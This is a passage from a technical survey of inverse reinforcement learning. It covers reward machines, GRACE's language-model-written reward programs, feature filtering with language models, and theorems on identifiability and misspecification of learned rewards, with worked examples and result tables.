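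The learner must know the environment's dynamics and the exact probability of each action after every history. It then finds a machine that explains the agent's behaviour in that environment, but another machine may explain it equally well and lead to different behaviour in other environments.

Shehab and colleagues tested two tasks on a 4-by-4 grid where the robot sometimes slips. In one, the robot carried items from a pickup point to a drop-off point and avoided a danger zone. In the other, it patrolled four areas in order. With 16 cells and four nodes, the bound on history length is 256 steps, but histories of up to nine steps were enough to recover both machines and their labels, apart from the arbitrary names of nodes and labels.

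The patrol task produced about 414 million conflicting pairs of histories, which took up 24.76 gigabytes. An active version of the method therefore starts from short histories and selects which longer ones to ask about. It prefers pairs of histories that lead to the same node in half of the remaining candidates. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, the learner can eliminate that half. If the agent acts the same, the learner can't eliminate any candidates, because an agent may act the same way in two different nodes.

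| Patrol task | All histories | Selected histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Conflicting pairs | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

With 200 candidates compared at a time, 29 of 30 trials reached the right answer within 13 steps. Asking about random pairs still left an average of 378 candidates, counting renamed copies separately, compared with 36 for the right answer alone.

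Shehab and colleagues call this a foundational step, not yet a practical method, because real data would give only estimates of the agent's probabilities. The learned labels are also tied to individual cells, so if someone moved the pickup point, the machine would keep sending the robot to the old one. The method does not learn what a pickup point looks like. Rules written in terms of tile colours would still apply after the move.

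### Reward programs from a language model

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), which Apple researchers first posted in October 2025, expresses the reward as Python code. A language model writes reward functions from demonstrations, and an evolutionary search improves them. In the experiments, the model received no description of the environment and none of its source code, but the reward functions could use the instruction given to the agent.

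1. Show the language model some expert trajectories and have it write an initial set of reward functions.
2. Score each function by how well it separates expert states from negative examples, which at first come mostly from an agent acting at random.
3. Pick a function, with a higher chance for better scores, and show the model its code, some states that it scored wrongly and the rewards it gave them. The model writes a revised version.
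4. Keep the best functions and go back to step 2. The experiments ran up to 100 rounds of this.
5. If necessary, train an agent on the best function, add its trajectories to the negative examples and return to step 2.

Fu and colleagues' AIRL uses the same score to train its discriminator. AIRL can follow the gradient of this score, but code has no gradient, so GRACE relies on trial and selection. Step 5 defends against loopholes, because any loophole the agent exploits then appears among the negative examples.

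One learned program is for BabyAI, a set of simulated mazes in which the agent gets instructions such as going to the red ball. Shortened and with simpler names, it works like this:

```
def reward(grid, target):
    agent = locate_agent(grid)
    if cell_ahead(agent, grid) == target:
        return 100
    d = distance_to_nearest(target, agent, grid)
    return 1 / (1 + d)
```

The last line guides the agent towards its target, but it also creates a possible loophole. An agent could stand next to the ball without facing it and collect 0.5 per step. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so this would earn at most 50, which is less than the reward for finishing. Anyone who can read the code can check this. Programs can also store variables between steps, so they can represent everything a reward machine can.

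### Results in mazes, on robots and on phones

Sapora and colleagues trained agents on GRACE's rewards, on the true reward, and with GAIL, an imitation method related to AIRL that also trains a discriminator. In BabyAI, GRACE used 8 expert demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. These are success rates on some of the 20 levels, three of which were new.

| BabyAI level | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
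|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Go to a door | 74% | 37% | 99% |
| Open a door in a given location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick up an object | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| New: open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| New: place an object between two others | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| New: sort two balls into two rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
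| Several tasks with one reward | 95% | 31% | 92% |

Training on GRACE's rewards sometimes led to a higher success rate than training on the true reward, because the true reward is given only on success, while GRACE's programs also reward progress. In those cases, GRACE's rewards were easier to learn from. The comparison with GAIL is less equal than the numbers of demonstrations suggest, because GAIL's reward model took images as input, while GRACE's programs took a grid of codes for objects and colours.

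Sapora and colleagues designed the three new levels because the language model may have seen the public ones during its training. The results do not settle that concern. On two of the levels, even agents trained on the true reward almost always failed. On the third, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded less than half as often as those trained on the true reward, although GRACE's programs separated expert states from negative ones perfectly on all the BabyAI tasks. Tien and colleagues had already found that rewards learned from preferences can also be accurate and still produce poor behaviour.

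MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which simulated robots learn to hop, walk or run. GRACE retrained an agent and updated its negative examples up to ten times, using about 2,000 language-model calls per task. GAIL and AIRL each learned from 200 demonstrations. The table shows average true reward over five runs.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
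| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did about as well as the neural networks on Hopper and Walker, where the differences were within the variation between runs. It did better than AIRL on Ant and worse than both networks on Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state. They also expect code to do poorly when the reward depends on images.

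For the phone experiments, the researchers used recordings of people setting timers and using the stopwatch in Android's Clock app, with 8 to 12 demonstrations per task. The negative examples came from other apps, such as Calculator and Settings. A reward could score well on this data partly by recognising the Clock app, so the perfect separation they report is weak evidence that the programs detect a finished task. They then trained agents on three clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, and published average learning curves but no final success rates.

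### What readers can find in the code

The timer program recognises the app and also rewards progress towards setting the timer. It gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab and up to 0.7 more for typing the right digits in order, and the reward is 100 once the digits match. For a five-minute timer, typed as 5, 0, 0, the rewards after each digit are 0.43, 0.67 and 100.

The same program shows how a language model's assumptions can enter a reward. If the instruction contains no digits, the code sets the target to one minute, so an agent told to set a timer for half an hour would earn the full reward of 100 for a one-minute timer. The code also counts the task as complete before the timer starts. Someone who reads the program can find both choices and change them in a line or two, but the search corrects only the assumptions that its examples contradict. In BabyAI, for example, an early program had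 the wrong code for a colour, and the search fixed it in a later version.

Readable code can also use spurious features. The printed program for Hopper adds to or subtracts from the reward depending on whether particular numbers in the robot's state are positive or negative, and its comments note that the expert's values tend to have those signs. If the numbers are in the benchmark's usual order, number 5 is the forward speed, so it is sensible to reward it when positive. But many of the other terms only describe how the expert's states differ from the learner's, and a robot with a different build might need different values to hop just as well.

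The comments are not reliable either. One describes its line as a strong bonus for negative values of the number at position 0, but the line doubles the negative value and adds it to the reward, which lowers the reward. With the other terms included, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2. Agents trained on GRACE's rewards for Hopper scored within 5 percent of those trained on the true reward, so the mistake would not have been visible in their scores.

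Sapora and colleagues also report two failures of GRACE. In the task with two doors, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order of opening them, the same problem as in the corridor. This is probably because only the last state of each BabyAI demonstration counted as a positive example, and both doors are open in that state whichever was opened first. In the ball-sorting task, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. A negative example that exposes the error can fix either failure, according to the paper, but a person or agent has to produce that example. The experiments did not include a deliberately planted false correlation or test a learned program on a changed robot. BabyAI varies its layouts, though, which is some evidence that the programs there do not depend on where objects are.

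### Language models that choose the features

A language model can also be used only to suggest or filter features. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) had a language model write short programs that detect events such as a ball rolling over an obstacle. They derive rewards from goals that people state in words rather than from behaviour, but detectors like these could supply the labels that a reward machine needs.

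Filtering is more common. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024) introduced LGA, which turns a scene into a list of features in words, uses a language model to pick the ones that matter for the task, and removes the rest. The robot then learns to copy demonstrations using the simplified scene. Filtering makes spurious correlations less likely, but it can also remove a feature that matters. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who throws away a can and avoids electronics on the way. The instruction is only about the can, so LGA drops the laptop from the scene, and the robot can't learn to avoid it.

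Peng and colleagues use a person's behaviour to detect such omissions. When the person acts differently in two scenes that look the same after filtering, the researchers prompt the language model for hidden preferences that could explain the change and for the probability of each. If one is clearly the most probable, the robot adopts it and filters the features again. Otherwise it asks the person. They report that the method captured people's preferences in simulation, in a user study and on a real Spot robot. It learns a policy rather than a reward, but the same filter could choose the inputs to a reward function.

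Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, apply the idea to inverse reinforcement learning. People give demonstrations along with instructions such as "stay away from the laptop". A language model marks each of the 19 numbers in the robot's state as relevant or irrelevant, and a neural network learns the reward by minimising

maximum entropy loss + λ × (change in reward when irrelevant numbers change).

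The second term comes from adding random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and measuring how much the reward changes. Hwang and colleagues chose this over setting the irrelevant numbers to zero, which loses useful information whenever the language model makes a mistake. If the instruction is vague, such as "stay away", another language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person meant. In simulation and on a real arm, the method did up to 15 percent better than earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

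With demonstrations only from room 1, the learned reward depends heavily on the language model, because those demonstrations fit any split of the penalty of 5 between the rug and the laptop. If the model marks the rug as irrelevant, the extra term is zero only when the whole penalty is on the laptop, and the robot goes the right way in room 2. If the model marks the laptop as irrelevant, the whole penalty goes to the rug and the robot loses 6. Making λ smaller does not prevent this, because the demonstrations from room 1 fit both answers equally well. Given demonstrations from both rooms, a learner with a small λ could correct the mistake, but a learner with the laptop's inputs set to zero could not.

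## Theorems on what behaviour reveals about reward, from 2021

Even unlimited crossings of room 1 would not reveal how the penalty of 5 is divided between the rug and the laptop. From 2021 onwards, researchers proved general results about what behaviour can reveal about a reward function. They also worked out how badly a learner can go wrong when its model of the person is wrong.

Economists face the same problem. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car buyers in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The economists inferred buyers' preferences from purchases made under that tax, then predicted what buyers would do under taxes Denmark had hardly ever tried. Two reward functions that fit the existing purchases equally well could give different predictions for a lower tax.

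### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Potential shaping, which came up earlier with AIRL, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward. In the discounted return from state s, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s). Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which shifts the value of every action in s by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Boltzmann choice probabilities do not change either, because the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) cancels from the numerator and denominator. Even someone who knew the exact probability of every action in every state could not detect the shaping.

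In their 2021 paper on identifiability, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch described all the rewards that fit a given behaviour. They assumed maximum causal entropy, a model in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping each choice random. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, the log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q now includes future bonuses and V is the softened maximum from GPIRL. Rearranging gives

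R(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state).

Behaviour determines the first term on the right. V can be any function of the state, and each choice gives a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour.

This is why the choice of features and form matters. In an environment with 100 states and 5 actions, the action probabilities provide 400 independent numbers, 4 for each state. The table compares that number with the size of different reward classes, assuming that the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factor and how noisy the person's choices are.

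| What the reward may depend on | Numbers to learn | Left undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Three listed features | 3 | 0, unless the features overlap |
| Current state | 100 | 1 |
| State and action | 500 | 100 |
| State, action and next state | 50,000 | 49,600 |

The entry of 1 for state-only rewards represents a constant added to the reward in every state, assuming the connected dynamics that AIRL's proof requires. Each richer class leaves more rewards that fit equally well, and unlimited data from the same environment would not reduce their number.

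A badly chosen feature can create the same ambiguity in a short list of features. Suppose someone adds progress towards the exit, measured as the reduction in distance at each step. Without discounting, this is potential shaping, with Φ equal to minus the distance. Its total over a complete walk is the starting distance whichever route the person takes, so demonstrations of complete walks give no information about its weight. A robot that gives it a large weight behaves normally as long as it has to finish the walk. If the robot may stay where it is, it could set off for the exit when the person would rather have stayed.

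### Watching the same person under other conditions

Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations generated under the same reward, but with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this analysis covers rewards that depend on the state and action but not on the next state.

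Suppose a person can go straight home for a reward of 0, or go by way of a shop. The walk to the shop has a reward of −1 and the walk from the shop has a reward of 2. With γ at 0.9, the detour is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 69 percent of the time. From this the learner can work out that

(first reward) + 0.9 × (second reward) = 0.8,

but it cannot find the two rewards separately. If the learner also sees the person choose with γ at 0.5, the detour is worth 0 and the person takes it half the time. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4 × (second reward) = 0.8, so the second reward is 2 and the first is −1.

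People rarely change their discount factor on request, so using a second environment is usually more practical. It still has to differ from the first in the right way. For example, crossings of both rooms determined the weights on rug and laptop when the reward was a weighted sum, but did not determine the rewards when it was a network.

### Preferences and planning errors

So far, we have assumed that the learner knows how the person chooses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) explains why the learner can't infer both this and the reward from behaviour. Three people who always take the long route in room 1 illustrate the problem.

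- One dislikes laptops and plans well.
- One likes laptops and walking, but always picks the route with the lowest reward.
- One has no preferences and takes the long route out of habit.

All three explanations fit every crossing. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest one does not rule out the absurd ones. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, and describing a habit requires no reward at all. Skalse and Abate summarise the result as showing that a learner that favours the simplest combination of reward and planner will always have degenerate solutions available.

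A learner therefore needs information about planning errors from outside the behaviour it is trying to explain, such as from cases where the reward is already known. Skalse and Abate cite a 2019 study in which Shah and colleagues learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Most methods instead assume a behavioural model, so it matters how wrong that assumption can be before the learned reward is wrong too.

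### When a wrong model of the person is harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave exact answers. In their framework, a behavioural model is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The person acts according to one function, g, while the learner assumes another, f. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward R_learned for which

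f(R_learned) = g(R_true).

The theorems use two standards for whether the learned reward is good enough. The weaker one requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stronger one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, which matters because real agents seldom find an optimal policy and have to choose among imperfect ones.

Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other. These are potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. For example, if a step is equally likely to end on a wet or dry floor, rewards of +1 and −1 for the two outcomes are equivalent to 0 for both.

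The model f is robust to g if every reward the learner could settle on is equivalent to the true one, f would succeed if it were correct, and the person never does anything that is impossible under f. By a short lemma, an error is harmless exactly when the person behaves as f predicts for some reward equivalent to their own. This gives the following results for the three usual models.

| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
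|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann choice | Any, if the person gives every action some probability and the best actions the most | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Those where the person acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Assuming that the demonstrator is exactly optimal does not meet the stronger standard, even when the assumption is true, because two rewards can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently.

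To see what errors the assumption of Boltzmann choice tolerates, suppose a person has three actions worth 5, 4 and 0, and picks the best one 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 infers that the best action is worth log 8, or 2.08, more than each of the others. It identifies the best action correctly but rates the other two as equal, although their values differ by 4. A robot that relies on these ratings and can't carry out the best action might then choose the worst.

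Maximum causal entropy is less robust to misspecification because it adds value to choices that leave more options open. Suppose door A leads to a single path with a reward of 0, and door B leads to ten equally good paths with a reward of 1 each. A Boltzmann chooser compares 1 with 0 and takes door B 73 percent of the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the ten paths add log 10, or 2.30, to the value of door B, so the model predicts that a person with these preferences would choose B far more often. To explain 73 percent, a learner that assumes maximum causal entropy has to conclude that the paths behind B are worse than the path behind A by 1.30. The mismatch between these two standard models therefore makes the learner rank the wrong door first.

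Neither Boltzmann choice nor maximum causal entropy is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even by the weaker standard. The same is true of any behavioural model in which shaping and redistribution of the reward leave behaviour unchanged. Here, any difference in the optimal policies counts as a failure, however small. Skalse and Abate wrote in 2023 that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a similar reward, but left the question for later work.

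### A distance between rewards

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong a reward is with the STARC distance, which removes differences that don't affect behaviour before comparing two rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other and measuring the length of the result does not work, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes it greatly without affecting behaviour, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite behaviour.

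1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that shaping and redistribution can turn it into, and take the one with the smallest length.
2. Divide this by its length, unless the length is zero.
3. Take half the distance between the two results.

Two rewards at distance 0 rank all policies in the same order, and two at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders. If θ is the angle between the two standardised rewards, the distance is sin(θ/2). A distance of 0.5 is a large error. Skalse and Abate describe it as the distance between nearly perpendicular rewards, but by their formula it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart.

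The distance depends on the environment. If we treat each room as one choice between two routes, the learned reward that penalises the rug is at distance 0 from the true reward in room 1 and distance 1 in room 2.

A small distance also limits regret. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The true reward lost is then at most

U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × distance,

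where U is a constant for the environment. A similar formula with a smaller constant gives a loss that some such replacement will reach. A small distance is thus both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC, an older and more widely used measure, lacks this property because it does not remove redistribution. Two rewards that always lead to the same behaviour can have an EPIC distance close to 1, the maximum.

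### Small mistakes with large effects

Skalse and Abate first examined small errors in the observed behaviour, which can come from limited data as well as from a wrong model. A person who prefers one of two options by 0.02 and makes Boltzmann choices with β = 1 picks the preferred option 50.5 percent of the time. A learner that estimates this rate as 49.5 percent infers the opposite preference, at a distance of 1 from the truth.

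This case is not very worrying, because the wrong choice loses only 0.02 of reward. The STARC distance makes it look worse because it ignores the size of a reward function. Considering only reward functions above some minimum size does not exclude such cases. In the shop example with γ at 0.9, a reward function that gives 90.01 and −100 for the two walks makes the detour worth 0.01, while one that gives 89.99 and −100 makes it worth −0.01. Both functions are large and they are close together, but they favour opposite choices.

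Skalse and Abate proved that the problem affects every behavioural model in which policies change continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy. If the reward class contains every reward of some fixed length, no limit on the error in behaviour, however strict, can guarantee a distance below the maximum of 1.

Their theorem on discounting answers the question from 2023. If shaping leaves behaviour unchanged under the assumed model, and the person's actions affect where they end up, then any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5.

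Suppose the person in the shop example discounts at 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.89. From the 69 percent of trips that include the shop, the learner concludes that

(first reward) + 0.89 × (second reward) = 0.8.

| Rewards that fit | Value of detour at 0.89 | Value of detour at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.98 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 89.8 and −100 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The learner has no evidence for choosing between these rows. If it picks −0.98 and 2, its mistake about discounting hardly matters. If it picks 89.8 and −100, an agent that uses this reward with the person's real discount factor will go straight home. Reducing the error in the discount factor tenfold does not help, because rewards ten times larger would produce the same reversal.

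Assuming the wrong dynamics causes similar trouble through redistribution. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid whose edges wrap round, so an agent leaving one side reappears on the other. On a slippery floor, an agent that tries to move right moves right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and the other three actions work the same way. On a firm floor, every action does what the agent intends.

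| Move that actually happens | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right, up or down | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1 and trying to go up or down earns 0, so the two rewards produce the same behaviour. On the firm floor, the agent moves right under reward 1 and left under reward 2. If a person with reward 2 walks on the slippery floor but the learner thinks the floor is firm, the learner sees them keep choosing right and infers that they like moving right, even though they would go left on a firm floor.

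### How far the worst cases apply to a restricted class

The theorems about discounting and dynamics allow any reward. A list of features excludes most rewards, possibly including the ones that cause the trouble. If the learner knows that neither reward in the shop example can be above 5 or below −5, then switching the discount factor from 0.89 to 0.9 changes the value of the detour by at most 0.05, which is too little to reverse a preference of 0.8. In longer tasks the changes can add up. If every step can have a reward of up to 5, the same switch can change the return by as much as 4.5.

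Skalse and Abate examined restricted classes of reward functions in 2023. If a behavioural model is robust to some error when all rewards are possible, it stays robust to that error when the class is smaller. But the negative results may no longer hold, because each depends on at least one pair of rewards that the learner confuses, and the smaller class may exclude that pair. In their extreme example, the class allows only one transition to have a reward. A wrong discount factor then does no harm, but only because it no longer affects which policies are optimal.

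Some common restrictions on the reward are too weak. Shaping and redistribution together can still change a reward that depends on the state and action but not on the next state, even though this restriction appears to rule out redistribution. The combined change adds γ times the expected Φ of the next state and subtracts Φ(s), and that expectation depends on the dynamics. AIRL's state-only rewards exclude these changes when the dynamics are connected.

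Prior knowledge can also be probabilistic. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the true reward is simple in some defined sense, and the learner always picks a simple reward if one fits. If the behavioural model is robust within the set of simple rewards, the learned reward is good enough with at least 95 percent probability. Skalse and Abate do not calculate such a probability for any particular set of features.

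All of this depends on whether the restricted class contains the true reward, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. A short list of features stops the learner from inferring rewards like 89.8 and −100, but it can also leave out the laptop. Their theorems show that a learner with a rich class has no guarantee, but not how often it fails. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong behavioural models sometimes caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. This suggests that learners do not usually end up with the worst reward that fits.

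### Options the person never considered

A learner can have the right rule for how people choose and still be wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers a preference for the spurious features of bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

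Suppose the person in room 1 cares only about the number of steps but does not know that the short route exists, so they always take the long one. If the robot assumes they know both routes, a larger penalty on the rug always fits their behaviour better, because no finite penalty makes the long route certain. The robot's estimate of the penalty therefore rises each time the person crosses the room.

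Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. The simulated person gave the best demonstration from their own set of options, and the robot applied the Boltzmann rule to a different set. The table gives the average regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real options. The "best option" is the best in either set, and a negative number means the mistake helped.

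| Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's and some extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's and some extra ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and some extra ones | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's and some extra ones | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change the robot's behaviour. The average in the last row comes from a few cases with high regret, the worst being 24.7. These happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the person chose between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that route and several that were shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava.

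Freedman and colleagues prove a result that explains why the first two rows mirror each other. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either set, and each pair of sets is as likely to occur one way round as the other. Swapping the robot's set with the person's then reverses the sign of the regret, so the average regret over all pairs is zero. Being wrong about the options is then harmless on average, although it can do harm in a particular case.

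Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options, because the disasters happen only when the person has options that the robot's set lacks. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In room 1, the robot with the larger set wrongly learns to avoid the rug and later takes 8 steps where 4 would do. A robot whose set contained only the long route would have learned nothing from the crossings.

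Most of these option sets were random, but one test used a realistic bias. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, since people tend to treat a goal as the end of a task. The robot also allowed for a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. This extra route led to a regret of 0.666.

### Low error on the data and high regret

The learner's data can also hide an error in the reward. Suppose a learned reward differs from the true one by e on average over the steps in the data, and the rarest possible kind of step makes up a share p of that data. The error on any one kind of step is then at most e/p, since a larger error would raise the average above e. By the same sum as for an incomplete list of features, an agent that follows the best policy for the learned reward has a regret of at most

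2e / (p(1 − γ)).

Suppose 1 step in 10,000 is on bare floor beside a laptop, and the learned reward is wrong by 5 there and correct everywhere else. The average error is 0.0005, which would be an excellent result in any test on similar data. But an agent that spends half its time there loses 2.5 per step. With γ at 0.95, the formula guarantees a regret below 1 only if the average error is below 0.0000025. If the data contain no such steps, as in room 1, p is zero and the formula gives no guarantee.

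Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied this mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They proved that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises the agent for moving away from a reference policy, as is common with language models. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot, which moved the spoon past the person's mouth, is a practical example of the mismatch.

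### A learner that cannot copy the expert

Some recent theorems assume that the reward class is correct and allow other parts of the problem to be wrong. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), the true reward is in the class, but the learner may be unable to act as the expert does. For example, a self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a humanoid robot's joints differ from a person's. The learner has to make some mistakes, and it needs to practise in the environment to find out which are serious.

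The learner looks for the policy with the smallest shortfall from the expert under the least favourable reward in the class. Without further assumptions, the amount of practice this takes can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner can ask how good any action is for the expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore introduce a measure of how limited the learner is, called the policy completeness error. At the states the expert visits, it compares the improvement available from the best possible actions with the improvement the learner can manage, and takes the worst case over all rewards in the class. With unlimited expert data, the learner's average loss compared with the expert is at most

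H × (completeness error) + H² × (planning error) + H × √(log(number of rewards) / n),

where H is the number of steps in the task and n is the number of training rounds.

For a task of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, a completeness error of 0.05, a planning error of 0.0001, 1,000 possible rewards and 10,000 rounds, the three terms are 5, 1 and 2.6, which total 8.6 out of a possible 100. Further training can reduce the last two terms, but the first is fixed by what the learner can do. Increasing the number of rewards to a million raises the last term only to 3.7, so a larger reward class adds little to that term, though it may also raise the completeness error. If no reward in the class accounts for the laptop, the bound does not cover the resulting loss, because the learner never checks its behaviour against a reward that penalises laptops.

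Earlier methods saved time by starting the learner's practice from states in the expert's demonstrations. This wastes effort if the learner can't reach those states by itself, as with a robot that can finish a backflip from halfway but can't get halfway. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also prove that adding starting states from a weaker demonstrator can help, if those states cover the ones that the best policy within the learner's abilities would visit.

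### Demonstrators who are all imperfect

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards without assuming a rule for how people choose. Someone declares a limit εₖ on how far each demonstrator k's return can fall below the best possible return, and the method keeps the rewards that satisfy all the limits. The constraints are linear, so a computer can check them efficiently. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, since otherwise shrinking a reward enough would satisfy any limit.

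Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues show that the set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is smaller than the share of time they spend on state-action pairs that nobody has visited before, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20 percent of their time on others, a limit below 0.004 is enough.

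They then bound how badly an optimal policy can score under any remaining reward. If one demonstrator has a limit of 0.02 and divides their time almost as an optimal policy would, with differences that add up to 0.1, then the optimal policy falls short by at most 0.12 under every remaining reward. A mixture of several demonstrators can replace this demonstrator. Another theorem doesn't require any demonstrator or mixture to be nearly optimal. It applies if every seriously wrong reward would make at least one demonstrator look worse than their limit allows. Kim and colleagues construct cases where maximum entropy learning and methods based on ranking demonstrators keep a fixed error while the first bound shrinks towards zero.

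The declared limits now replace the assumptions of a behavioural model. A limit that is too low can rule out the true reward, while one that is too high rules out very little. As with Ng and Russell's constraints, a constant reward always satisfies the limits, so the method still needs another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. The limits also cannot distinguish the rug from the laptop in room 1, because for each limit, either both rewards satisfy it or neither does.
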